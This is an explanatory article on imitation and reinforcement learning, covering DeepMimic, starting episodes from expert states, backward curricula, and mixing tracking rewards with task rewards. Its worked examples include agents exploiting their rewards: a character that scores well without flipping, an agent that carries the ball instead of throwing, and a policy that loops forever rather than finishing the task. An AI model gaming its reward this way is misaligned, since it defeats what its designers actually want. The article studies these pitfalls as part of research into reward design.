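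The simulated humanoid weighs 45 kg, so a push of 720 newtons for 0.2 seconds changes its speed by about 3 metres per second. Nobody had pushed the characters during training. Peng and colleagues suspect that the random variation in the policy's own actions, which the learning algorithm needs to explore, kept knocking the characters slightly off balance, so they learned to recover. Noise in an expert's recordings helps a clone similarly, but the expert has to demonstrate each recovery.

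These characters clearly outperform the recorded trajectory, which contains no response to a push. Whether they outperform the person in the clip is unknown, because nobody pushed that person. Peng and colleagues compared their policies with an earlier animation system and found them at least as robust. An ordinary clone can't be trained for comparison, because the clips contain no actions to copy, but theory gives a reason to expect an advantage over clones in general. AIhub's *a unifying game theoretic framework for imitation learning* (2021) describes bounds on how far errors can compound. On one reading of these bounds, a learner needs either a simulator or an expert who answers queries to perform reliably, and tracking uses a simulator.

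An agent whose body differs from the expert's also needs different actions, as the running clip showed on the Atlas robot. With other clips, policies trained on Atlas did about as well as those trained on the humanoid at walking (0.988) and somewhat worse at the backflip (0.630 against 0.729). The gap was largest for the spin kick (0.477 against 0.748). Another character was trained to imitate a landing on flat ground while jumping off a two-metre ledge, and it learned to land from that height. In each case the agent handled a situation the expert never faced, using actions the expert never showed, but the reward still measured only how closely the agent's motion resembled the clip.

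### References that no body can follow

Peng and colleagues also trained characters under the moon's gravity, where following the clip exactly is impossible. Suppose a kick keeps the character in the air for 0.4 seconds. Its centre of mass rises about 20 cm on Earth but only about 3 cm on the moon. If the character keeps to the clip's timing, its whole body is about 16 cm too low at the top of the jump, which lowers the reward for that step by roughly 0.17. The pose and velocity terms, which carry three quarters of the weight, can still reach their maximum. The spin kick scored 0.792 on the moon and 0.748 on Earth, while the cartwheel fell from 0.804 on Earth to 0.688 on the moon. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

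The clip conflicts only mildly with the laws of physics here, but other references cause more serious problems. In *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation*, Kim, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) wanted a two-wheeled robot with a heavy movable upper body to do a front flip. Their expert was a hand-written controller that flipped the simulated robot off a table. During the flip, the robot's joints hit their limits and its parts collided, and a separate controller had to take over for the landing. An agent tracking such a reference has to deviate from it to avoid damage.

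Kim and colleagues trained a policy on the controller's trajectory, recorded what it did in simulation, and then trained a new policy with that recording as the reference. The new reference is physically possible because a simulated robot has already performed it. They also relaxed the tracking reward so that it did not penalize errors within a set tolerance, and they excluded the steering and the rear wheel from it.

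The flip succeeded in 49% of training episodes when the reference was the controller's trajectory, and in 93% when it was the first policy's. The second result took an extra round of training, because the first policy had to be trained before it could supply a reference. Longer training on the controller's trajectory might have narrowed the gap, but probably not for harder stunts. When the robot had to flip up onto a 70 cm box, a policy that imitated the controller never succeeded, because the controller's flip had too little height and rotation. Policies that imitated the first and second policies' ground-level flips succeeded in 91.9% and 95.5% of trials, respectively. The ground-level flip also worked repeatedly on real robots.

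These agents outperformed the expert by a wide margin, since the controller could only flip down from a table and could not land by itself. The flips improved because of limits on landing speed, power, joint angles and motor force, not because of imitation. An agent rewarded only for imitating its own achievable performance can at best repeat it. If the agent violated any limit, the episode ended and it lost all later reward. After the landing, a further reward favoured standing still. The designers expressed much of the task through these limits and rewards. They also decided by eye when another round was needed, and trimmed the trajectories by hand.

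A designer can also repair the reference before training starts. In *Direct Dynamic Retargeting for Humanoid Imitation Learning from Videos*, Roux, De Matteïs and colleagues (2026) call a trajectory feasible if some sequence of motor commands produces it in a physics simulator. The usual way to transfer a human movement to a robot is to find, for each video frame, the robot posture that geometrically best fits the person's, without checking whether the robot could balance in it. Some methods then have a simulated robot follow those joint angles as closely as it can. Roux and colleagues instead search directly for motor commands that keep the simulated robot's hands, feet and other key points close to the person's. Their program tries 1,024 command sequences at a time, keeps the ten best, and samples new ones around them.

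They trained policies on all three kinds of reference and measured how far the hands and feet ended up from those of the person, scaled to the robot's size. For the largest of their three robots, averaged over a squat, a kung-fu movement and a walk, the errors were:

| Reference used in training | Physically feasible | Error of hands and feet |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric fit | Generally not | 92 mm |
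| Simulated robot following the geometric fit's joint angles | Yes | 130 mm |
| Direct search | Yes | 69 mm |

The middle row shows that a feasible reference is not enough. The simulated robot had followed the wrong joint angles faithfully, and the policy then reproduced the resulting errors. Training on an impossible reference worked better in this case, because the policy could find its own physically possible compromise. A high tracking score can hide this difference, because the return measures closeness to the reference, which itself differed from the expert's motion. On a smaller robot, the policy trained on the geometric walk earned a slightly higher return than the one trained on the direct search's walk (87.8 against 86.2), although its hands and feet were farther from the person's (69 mm against 45 mm).

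### What matching the expert guarantees

Suppose the designer wants good performance on a task but cannot write down its reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed what an agent can still achieve by matching the expert. They assume that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, each between 0 and 1:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

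For a driver, the features might be whether the car is in the middle lane and whether it has just hit something. The weights are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1. Let μ(π) be the list of discounted feature totals that policy π collects on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The expected return is then w · μ(π), the weighted sum of these totals. If the agent's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, the difference in return is

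|w · μ(π) − w · μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖ ≤ ε

where π_E is the expert. This holds for every permitted choice of weights, so the agent performs about as well as the expert without anyone knowing the reward. To find such an agent, the algorithm looks for weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin, trains the best policy for those weights, and repeats until no weights give the expert a margin above ε. The final result is a random mixture of these policies.

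Matching the expert's totals is easier than tracking the expert's states. Abbeel and Ng point out that a reward for following one recorded trajectory would be useless on a highway, where the traffic is different each time. A driver can match the expert's average speed and number of collisions in any traffic. An agent that tracks the expert perfectly also matches the expert's totals, so the guarantee covers that agent too.

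The inequality means that the agent can be neither much worse nor much better than the expert. Suppose a robot arm's reward has two features, one for having the object at the target and one for being too close to a person, with weights 0.5 and −0.5. If the expert's totals are 20 and 5, its return is 7.5. An arm that delivered the object equally well but kept its distance would have totals of 20 and 0 and a return of 10. An agent that matches the expert never finds this policy, because it also matches the expert's total of 5 for being too close.

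*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) showed that the upper limit disappears if the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad, even without knowing the weights. Reversing the bad features, so that "too close to a person" becomes "far enough from a person", makes every weight positive or zero, and the weights can then be scaled to add up to 1. The agent looks for the policy with the largest advantage over the expert under the least favourable weights. If the expert's feature totals are 20 and 15 and the agent's are 22 and 18, the agent is ahead by at least 2, whatever the weights are. Apart from estimation errors, this guaranteed advantage can be zero but not negative, because for any fixed weights some policy is at least as good as the expert.

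Syed and Schapire tested both methods in a simple driving game, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and ignored other cars, with 1.1 collisions per second. The matching agent copied both the speed and the collisions, while the agent trained with knowledge of which features were good drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The matching agent reproduced this behaviour exactly, while the other agent drove at medium speed, hit no cars and stayed on the road.

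That last agent drove just like one that Syed and Schapire trained with no expert. Its improvement over the bad expert therefore came from knowing which features were good, and the recordings added nothing. With the fast expert, the recordings mattered because the agent had to match the expert's speed in case speed was all that counted. If the designer is unsure whether a feature is good or bad, they must include both the feature and its opposite. If they have to do this for every feature, the guaranteed advantage is zero and the agent just mimics the expert.

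## Starting training episodes from the expert's states

Reference-state initialisation uses the expert's recording only to choose where training episodes begin, so unlike a tracking reward, it doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward. An agent that has only a task reward can also use it. In one set of robot experiments, agents that started from the expert's states did as well without a tracking reward as with one.

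### Learning a backflip from the middle

Suppose every training episode in DeepMimic begins with the character standing on the ground. To collect the full reward for a backflip, it has to jump with the right height and rotation, turn over and land. The algorithm can learn only from rewards the character has received, but random movements almost never produce a complete flip. Peng and colleagues also point out that until the character can land, it gets a lower return from jumping than from staying on its feet. The algorithm therefore makes jumping less likely.

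With reference-state initialisation, the program begins each episode by giving the character the pose and velocities from a random frame of the clip, and it sets the clock to the same moment. The velocities matter, because a character placed upside down without any rotation would simply drop on its head. The character can now learn the flip from the end:

- Some episodes begin just before the landing. The character only has to stay upright, which it sometimes manages by chance, so the policy learns to land.
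- Other episodes begin upside down in mid-air. The character already has height and spin, and moving its limbs in the right way brings it to a position from which it can land.
- Some episodes begin on the ground. A jump that happens to lead into one of those mid-air states now earns a high return, so the algorithm makes that jump more likely.

These episodes occur in random order throughout training. DeepMimic also trains a second network to estimate the policy's expected return from each state. Because the character visits mid-air states from the beginning, this network can learn their value long before the character can jump into them. Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018), an account of DeepMimic for general readers, describes the starting states as a hint.

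### Ten correct steps in a row

A simple chain shows how much this can help. Suppose a reward lies at the end of a path of ten steps. At each step the agent must pick the right one of two actions, and a wrong choice ends the episode. An untrained agent picks at random, so it succeeds from the start with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If episodes begin equally often in each of the ten states on the path, the average probability of success is

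(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/1,024) / 10 ≈ 0.1

About one episode in ten now earns the reward. Half of these successes come from episodes that start in the last state, where a single correct choice is enough, so the agent tends to learn the last step first and then work backwards.

| Final steps already learned | Success from the start | Success from a random state on the path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 10% |
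| 1 | 1 in 512 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 60% |
| 9 | 1 in 2 | 95% |

The advantage grows with the length of the task. In a 20-step task, an untrained agent succeeds in about one in a million episodes if it starts at the beginning, but in about one in 20 if it starts at a random state on the path. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes an even harder chain, in which two of the three actions lead backwards. With a chain length of 50, a random agent needs more than 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal.

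### Why the agent can leave the expert's path

An agent that starts an episode in one of the expert's states can still act differently from the expert. In the robot arm example, the expert takes 10 steps to carry the object around the box, while lifting it over the box takes 6. With a reward of 1 on delivery and γ = 0.99, the expert's route gives a return of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 and the shortcut gives 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.941. Starting half of the training episodes elsewhere doesn't change these returns. The best action in a state depends on the rewards that can follow it, not on how often training begins there. An optimal policy therefore earns the highest possible return from every starting state, and from any mixture of them.

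The harder question is whether training finds such a policy. Kakade and Langford studied this using a *restart distribution* μ, which gives the probability that a training episode begins in each state. They wanted good performance from the real starting states, which have distribution D. They measured this performance by η_D(π), the expected return of policy π from D, multiplied by 1 − γ to give an average reward per step.

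Suppose training has stopped at a policy π that offers little room for improvement. More exactly, take the most that one better action could add in each state, and average this over the states that π visits when it starts from μ. If the average is below ε, then

η_D(π*) − η_D(π) ≤ ε / (1 − γ)² × max_s [d*(s) / μ(s)]

Here π* is an optimal policy, and d*(s) is the discounted share of time it spends in state s when starting from D. The last factor, which *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) calls the distribution mismatch coefficient, is large if training rarely starts in a state that π* often visits.

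Suppose an optimal policy divides its time equally among ten states. If training starts equally often in each of them, the factor is 1. If one of these states gets only one start in a thousand, the factor is at least 100. If every episode begins in the first state, the factor is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is also loose, since 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000 for γ = 0.99, so it is more useful for choosing where to start episodes than for predicting performance.

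Kakade and Langford suggest starting in states that an optimal policy is likely to visit. An expert's recordings provide one guess at those states, but how good it is depends on the expert. If the expert always goes around the box, the starting distribution μ gives no weight to states above the box, and the guarantee no longer holds. The agent may still discover the shortcut over the box by exploring, but the starting states don't help it.

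An argument for choosing the starting moment uniformly within a recording draws on *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which analyses training that begins at random time steps. Every time step then gets at least a fixed share of the starts, however bad the current policy is, and the paper's bound gets worse as the smallest share shrinks. Choosing uniformly protects against the worst case by making the smallest share as large as possible, but other weightings may suit a particular task better.

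### What limited networks and limited data change

Changing the starting states doesn't change the best action in each state, but a neural network may be unable to choose the best action in *every* state. Training then trades off errors in some states against errors in others, and the starting states affect that trade-off. Suppose a robot's camera cannot distinguish situations where the gripper should close from those where it should stay open. Closing is right in 80% of these cases in training, because many episodes begin near the object, but in only 10% in real use. The policy that does best in training always closes the gripper, so it is right 10% of the time in real use, while a policy that never closed it would be right 90% of the time. Kakade and Langford warn more generally that the best policy for the restart distribution, within a restricted class, may perform badly from the real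 start. They suggest including some real starts in the mixture.

Even a network that can represent the best policy has to learn it from a limited number of episodes. The arm in the example first learns to finish the job from states near the end of the expert's route. When an episode begins at the real start, the easiest way for the arm to earn a reward is to reach a state from which it can already finish, and those states lie on the route around the box. The algorithm can reinforce the shortcut only after the arm has completed it by chance. Starting episodes from the expert's states may therefore bias the agent towards the expert's route, even though the reward does not.

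### Early termination

DeepMimic also ends an episode as soon as the character's torso or head touches the ground, and the character gets no reward for the remaining time. This *early termination* discourages falling and keeps useless experience out of the training data. A 20-second episode has 600 steps. If an untrained character falls after one second and the episode continues, it spends 570 of those steps struggling on the ground. If each episode ends at the fall, the same 600 steps contain 20 attempts at the movement.

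Early termination, unlike reference-state initialisation, changes the task, because an agent that falls can get no further reward, even if it could have got up again. Designers have to switch the rule off for movements such as rolling on the ground. Ending the episode when the agent strays too far from the recording is even more restrictive, since it would also penalise a useful shortcut.

Peng and colleagues measured how much each technique contributed by leaving out one at a time. They tested the resulting policies from a fixed starting state and without early termination, so the scores differ slightly from those in the earlier comparison of skills. A score of 1 again means a perfect match with the clip.

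| Skill | Both techniques | No reference states | No early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spin kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Early termination made by far the larger difference to the scores. Without it, the character in the backflip experiment fell over and then mimed the movement on the ground. Reference states seem to matter much less. The spin kick scored 0.01 higher without them, but that difference is too small to be meaningful when most figures come from a single run.

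The policy that scored 0.730 on the backflip never flips. It hops slightly backwards and stays upright, yet scores 92% as much as the policy that does flip. The reward depends mostly on joint rotations, so a character can apparently earn much of it by bending its limbs at the right moments. The case for reference states in this experiment therefore depends on watching the movements. Peng and colleagues say they saw the same behaviour in repeated runs.

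### Adapting the starting states

Stronger numerical evidence comes from Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *SFV*, who trained characters on movements that a program had reconstructed from YouTube videos. They trained three policies for each condition and averaged the scores:

| Skill | Fixed start | Reference states | Adapted states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.086 | 0.602 | 0.741 |
| Cartwheel | 0.362 | 0.738 | 0.824 |
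| Front flip | 0.435 | 0.658 | 0.708 |
| Handspring | 0.358 | 0.464 | 0.696 |

The last column shows the effect of correcting the starting states during training. Movements reconstructed from video tend to jitter, so a recorded frame may contain an unnatural joint velocity, and a character that starts there must first recover from that error. The team therefore trained a second learner to propose starting states. It begins with the recorded states at ten evenly spaced moments, adds random variation, and gradually favours variants that lead to a higher return. It can't do well just by proposing easy starts, because the character still has to follow the whole movement to earn the full reward.

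### Working backwards from one demonstration

A designer can also choose the order of the starting states. In a *backward curriculum*, the first episodes begin just before the end of a demonstration, and the starting point moves earlier as the agent improves. In the ten-step chain, the agent has to find only one new correct choice at a time. If one success is enough to learn a step, this takes about two attempts per step, or 20 in total. An agent that always starts at the beginning needs 1,024 attempts on average for its first success. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, tested such chains and found that training time grew with the square of the chain's length under a backward curriculum, but exponentially with ordinary starts.

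Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player explores a series of chambers, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding traps. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen first placed the agent right in front of a key, which it could reach with one jump, then halfway up the ladder leading to the key, then before the skull the player must jump over. They kept moving the starting point back whenever at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the score the demonstrator earned from that point on. The agent was rewarded only for its score in the game and not for imitating the demonstrator.

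The trained agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration, and took about 12 minutes instead of 15. Much of its play resembled the demonstration, but it collected more diamonds and used a key that reappears after some time, which the demonstrators had not known about. The agent therefore outperformed both the recording and the people who made it. But the demonstrators were novices who had used a tool to rewind the game and correct their mistakes. Expert players have reported scores more than ten times as high without such a tool.

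The agent's advantage was also fragile. When the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to about 10,000. Salimans and Chen note that such disturbances also hurt human players, though apparently less. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so they couldn't check how consistently the method works. The method failed on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall, where they found no settings that worked for the whole curriculum.

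Some findings conflict on whether the order of starting states matters. *Backplay* (2018), which also trains backwards from a demonstration, describes earlier work on Atari games that started from random demonstration states and could outperform the demonstrator. But Salimans and Chen found that they needed a gradual curriculum to get any benefit from their demonstration. Task length may explain the difference. In a chain of 10,000 steps, an untrained agent that starts at random moments succeeds in one episode in 10,000, while one that starts at the last step succeeds half the time.

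With several demonstrations, using one schedule to move the starting point back can cause problems, because the experts may have taken different routes. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) therefore uses a separate schedule for each demonstration. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses no demonstrations. The robot starts close to the goal, and short random movements from there generate the next, slightly more distant starting states.

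### Language models that start from partial solutions

For a language model solving a mathematics problem, the state is the problem plus the text written so far. Starting from an expert's state therefore means giving the model a *prefix*, the first part of a correct solution, and rewarding it if it reaches the right answer. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposed starting near the end of a demonstration, as Salimans and Chen had done.

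Hard problems cause the same difficulty as a long chain of steps. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight answers and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, all eight fail 99% of the time. If a prefix raises the success rate to 30%, all eight fail 6% of the time.

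Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, collected 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. They let the model keep trying until it produced one correct solution to each problem. They then took three prefixes from each solution, each covering 40% to 80% of the solution's length, and trained the model on the problems both with and without prefixes. They used the prefixes only as starting points and did not train the model to reproduce them.

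They also proved that the prefixes don't change the goal of training, provided that the recorded solutions are correct and the model can represent a single policy that produces all of them. That policy gets the highest possible score both on the original problems and on those with prefixes. Any policy that maximises the sum of the two scores must therefore maximise each of them, without the kind of compromise that the robot with the poor camera had to make.

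On the training problems without prefixes, the model finished more than 45 percentage points ahead of the best alternative, which cloned the solutions and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. It matched that alternative with half the computation, including the computation used to collect the solutions. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition not used in training, its first-attempt success rate rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. The agent clearly outperformed its "expert", which was the same model before training and rarely solved the training problems. It could not outperform the recorded solutions on correctness, because Setlur and colleagues had kept only correct ones.

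The model didn't always keep to the expert's approach. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in almost 90% of its answers. During training it used this theorem less and less, and increasingly turned to another that had appeared in fewer than 2% of its answers. The change carried over to attempts without a prefix. This evidence comes from a single problem, and the team tracked strategies by searching for keywords.

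Training only on problems with prefixes also improved the model's performance on problems without them. In the ten-step chain, this would be impossible if the agent learned each state separately, because practicing the last five steps would teach it nothing about the first five. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so training on some states can improve or worsen its behavior in others. Performance without prefixes improved more slowly when all the training prefixes were very long.

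Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, found that staying close to the expert's solutions narrowed what a model explored. They trained small language models to use a simulated online shop. Episodes started first from points in successful recordings, working backwards from the end, and later from situations the models had reached themselves. The average number of different situations that a group of eight attempts reached fell from 4.1 to 2.2 during the backward stage and rose to 6.7 early in the second stage. The success rate was 68.8% with the backward stage alone and 74.7% with both stages. Also judging early actions by how often the model succeeded from the situations they led to raised it to 80.2%.

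Other recent methods vary how much help the model gets. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the length of the prefix during training. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) supplies part of an expert's solution only when the model's own attempts have failed.

### Resets, valid states and coverage

All these methods except jump-start reinforcement learning, described below, need a way to put the agent into a chosen state. This is trivial for text and easy in most simulators and games, but on a physical robot it takes manual work, and some states, such as the middle of a backflip, can't be set up at all. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers agents that train without resets. A second controller can bring such an agent back between attempts. It doesn't have to return the agent to the usual start, and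 the theory of restart distributions suggests aiming for states that an optimal policy would visit.

*Jump-start reinforcement learning* avoids artificial resets in another way. Every episode begins at the real start, and an existing policy acts until the learner takes over. As the learner improves, it takes over earlier, until it performs the whole task. The method requires an expert that can act during training, so recordings of the expert aren't enough.

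The recorded states must also be complete and physically possible. If a recording places the gripper's fingers slightly inside the object, a simulator may push the two apart violently, and the agent learns to handle an event that never occurs in reality. Some agents also have a memory, and recordings of the expert don't include its contents. Salimans and Chen therefore replayed the moments before each starting point, so that the agent's memory was in a suitable state when it began to act.

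Finally, a recording covers only the situations that the expert encountered. If the expert never dropped the object, no episode begins with the object on the floor, so the agent practices picking it up only after dropping it. *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) instead starts episodes from states in the agent's best attempts and updates these states as the agent improves. They are physically possible because the agent has already reached them, and they can lie on routes that no expert has taken.

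## Adding the tracking reward to the task reward

An agent with only a sparse task reward may never succeed, and so never learn anything. An agent with only a tracking reward does best by repeating the recording, detours included. Many designers therefore combine the two. At each step the agent receives

r = (1 − ς) r_task + ς r_track

where the weight ς (a form of the Greek letter sigma) lies between 0 and 1. With ς = 0 only the task counts, and with ς = 1 only resemblance to the expert. Returns combine in the same proportions, because a return is a sum of rewards. An agent trained on this mixture can outperform the expert, but the weight decides how much better another route has to be before the agent prefers it.

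### What the best policy for the mixture can lose

Let J_task(π) and J_track(π) be the average task return and tracking return of a policy π, and suppose that π has the highest possible mixed return. It then does at least as well on the mixture as the expert, π_E:

(1 − ς) J_task(π) + ς J_track(π) ≥ (1 − ς) J_task(π_E) + ς J_track(π_E)

Moving the tracking terms to the right and dividing by 1 − ς gives

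J_task(π) ≥ J_task(π_E) + ς/(1 − ς) × [J_track(π_E) − J_track(π)]

If the expert tracks perfectly, no policy can earn a higher tracking return, so the bracket is zero or positive and the agent is at least as good at the task as the expert. If the agent earns less tracking reward because it leaves the expert's path, it must be strictly better at the task, because only a higher task return can offset the loss.

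This result assumes that the agent can do what the expert does, which may not hold if their bodies differ. The condition on the expert can also fail. A baseball pitcher aiming at a new target moves differently than he did in an old recording. An agent that repeats the recording exactly then earns more tracking reward than the pitcher, so the inequality no longer guarantees that it hits the target as well as he does.

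The same argument works with the best policy for the task, π*, in place of the expert:

J_task(π*) − J_task(π) ≤ ς/(1 − ς) × [J_track(π) − J_track(π*)]

If the tracking reward lies between 0 and 1 at every step, no tracking return can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so the agent's loss is at most

ς / ((1 − ς)(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.95 and ς = 0.01, this is about 0.2. If the task reward also lies between 0 and 1 at every step, the best possible task return is 1/(1 − γ) too. The bound reaches that value at ς = 0.5, so for ς ≥ 0.5 it doesn't rule out an agent that earns no task reward.

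### When a shortcut is worth taking

Suppose the expert takes 12 steps to reach a goal, and a shortcut takes 8. Arrival pays 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.95. The tracking reward is 1 for each step along the expert's route and 0 for any other step. Counting the reward for the t-th step as γᵗ, the expert's route has a task return of 0.95¹² ≈ 0.540 and a tracking return of 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹² ≈ 8.73. The shortcut has a task return of 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.663 and no tracking return. The agent prefers the shortcut only if

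(1 − ς) × 0.663 > (1 − ς) × 0.540 + ς × 8.73

which requires ς to be below about 0.014. The weight has to be this small because arrival pays once, while tracking pays at every step. The shortcut gains 0.123 in task return and gives up 71 times as much in tracking return.

A third option is to walk back and forth along the expert's route forever. It never reaches the goal, but it has a tracking return of 19.

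| Behaviour | Task return | Tracking return | Mixed return, ς = 0.01 | ς = 0.03 | ς = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.66 | 0 | **0.66** | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Expert's route | 0.54 | 8.73 | 0.62 | **0.79** | 1.36 |
| Back and forth on the route | 0 | 19 | 0.19 | 0.57 | **1.90** |

Above ς = 0.05, the agent does best by never finishing the task. This doesn't contradict the first inequality, because the expert stops collecting tracking reward when it finishes the task and so no longer has the highest tracking return. Ending the tracking reward when the recording ends removes this incentive, though it also penalises an agent for being faster than the expert.

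Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2019) warn of the same problem in *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space*. Their learned imitation reward was always positive, which they note can lead an agent to walk around the goal without reaching it. In their experiments, training with this reward usually failed. They therefore subtracted a constant from it, so that the agent earned about zero per step when the network couldn't tell its behaviour from the expert's, and gained nothing by prolonging the episode.

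Thumm and colleagues gave the imitation reward only a small weight in their robot experiments. Potential-based shaping rewards the change in closeness to the expert's path. It leaves the best policy unchanged at any weight, so it avoids the trade-off between imitation and task reward.

### Kicking and throwing at a target

In DeepMimic, Peng and colleagues gave imitation a weight of 0.7 and the task 0.3. At such weights the bound on the agent's loss guarantees nothing, so only an experiment can show what the mixture does. The tasks were the spin kick and the baseball pitch at randomly placed targets. The task reward grew as the foot or the ball approached the target, and stayed at 1 after a hit. Besides the agents with both rewards and with imitation alone, Peng and colleagues trained agents with only the task reward. They tested each in 100 trials:

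| Task | Both rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a target with a spin kick | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Throw a ball at a target | 75% | 5% | 93% |

Adding the imitation reward improved performance on the kick but worsened it on the throw. The best policy for the task reward alone is at least as good at the task as any other policy, but training doesn't always find it. The task-only agent apparently settled on a mediocre way of reaching the target, while the agent that also imitated the recording learned a kick it could aim. An imitation reward can therefore improve an agent's performance at the task by making a good policy easier to find, even though it can lower, but never raise, the performance of the best policy.

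In the throwing task, the agent trained only on the task reward ran towards the target with the ball instead of throwing it. This was a legitimate solution because the reward depended on the ball's distance from the target, not on how the ball got there. Adding the imitation reward lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points, which is a loss if the designer only wanted the ball to arrive. But if the designer wanted a throw, the task reward was incomplete and the recording supplied the missing requirement. The gap is too large to come from chance in the 100 trials, but like most DeepMimic figures, it probably comes from a single training run.

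Combining the two rewards also let characters do things that no recording showed. With a clip of a person running on flat ground and a reward for moving forward, a simulated human learned to cross gaps of up to a metre and get past walls of up to 40 cm. Another character, given only a clip of walking straight ahead, learned to turn to follow a winding beam. Here the task reward forced the agent to depart from the recording, because repeating the recorded motion would have made it fall. A shortcut gives an agent less incentive to depart from the recording, since it can still reach the goal without taking the shortcut.

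Peng and colleagues note that designers have to choose the relative weight with some care. Several later methods adjust it automatically.

### Lowering the weight during training

If the recording mainly helps the agent get started, the designer can reduce its weight later. As ς approaches zero, so does the bound on the agent's loss. In the 12-step example, the shortcut becomes the better choice once the weight drops below 0.014. But the agent still has to discover the shortcut, which is less likely after long practice on the expert's route.

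Żołna and colleagues gave the agent the imitation reward less often as its success rate rose. At the start of each episode, the program switches the reward on with a probability of one minus the recent success rate, so an agent that succeeds in 80% of episodes gets imitation reward in only 20% of them. The agent is also told whether the reward is on, so it can learn to act like the expert when it is on and pursue only the task when it is off, instead of having to find one behaviour that suits both.

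They tested this on small maps with traps, where the learner often had different moves from the expert. When the learner had all of the expert's moves plus extra ones, such as diagonal steps, it reached the goal in about 15% fewer steps than a learner whose imitation reward was always on. In a three-dimensional maze from the game Doom, the reduction was about 10% for a learner with the expert's controls and up to 50% for one that couldn't turn left. The always-on reward had evidently slowed the learner that couldn't turn left by pushing it to imitate an expert that did.

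These figures compare two learners, but in some cases the learner also outperformed the expert. On one type of map, some learners reached the goal more often than the expert, which moved one square at a time. These learners could jump over traps, so part of their advantage came from having better moves. They learned to use those moves even though no recording showed them.

Robot hands present a similar problem, because their fingers differ from human ones in number, width and strength. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *UniBYD*, trained simulated hands with two, three and five fingers on recordings of people handling objects. At first the agent gets only an imitation reward. After this initial phase, the program computes

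f = 2 × (success rate − 0.2), kept between 0 and 1

and multiplies the full imitation weight by 1 − f and the full weight of a reward for success by f. At a success rate of 20%, imitation still has its full weight. At 45% both weights are at half their maximum, and at 70% the imitation weight has fallen to a small minimum.

| Robot hand | Imitation reward only | With the success reward and schedule |
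|---|---|---|
| Two fingers | 25% | 56% |
| Three fingers | 20% | 65% |
| Five fingers | 14% | 63% |
| Two hands with five fingers each | 33% | 47% |

The agents found grips that the people hadn't used. In one recording, a person holds a mug with three fingers through the handle. The robot's fingers were too wide for this, and an earlier method that imitated the grip dropped the mug. The new agent put two fingers through the handle and braced the mug with the little finger. A three-fingered hand supported the bottom of a flask with its third finger, while the imitation-only agent pinched the flask between two fingertips.

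Yet none of these agents could beat the person at this task, because Tian and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the object stayed within 3 cm and 30 degrees of its recorded path at every moment. The agent could choose its grip, but not a better way to move the object. The table also doesn't show how much the schedule contributed, because the agents in the second column had both a success reward and a falling imitation weight, while those in the first had neither.

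In *EaDex*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of lowering the imitation weights during training. They filmed people's hands with a single depth camera, which gives cheap but noisy recordings, and trained three kinds of simulated robot hand to open a box, a waffle iron and a mixer. The agents had a task reward, a reward for touching the object in sensible places and two imitation rewards, one for the hand's state and one for its commands. For one group of agents, the imitation weights stayed fixed. For the other, the program reduced the weights by a constant factor each time the agent had maintained good contact with the object for a while, down to a minimum. Everything else was the same, including the amount of training.

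Across the nine combinations of hand and object, the success rate averaged 23.5% with fixed weights and 36.5% with falling weights. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the recordings, which the agents with fixed weights had to keep imitating. This explanation is plausible and fits the first inequality, because noisier recordings make it less likely that good behaviour also earns the most tracking reward. The comparison shows that lowering the weight helped, but not that the agents outperformed the people they imitated, who could presumably open a waffle iron nearly every time.

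### Separate episodes for imitation and for the task

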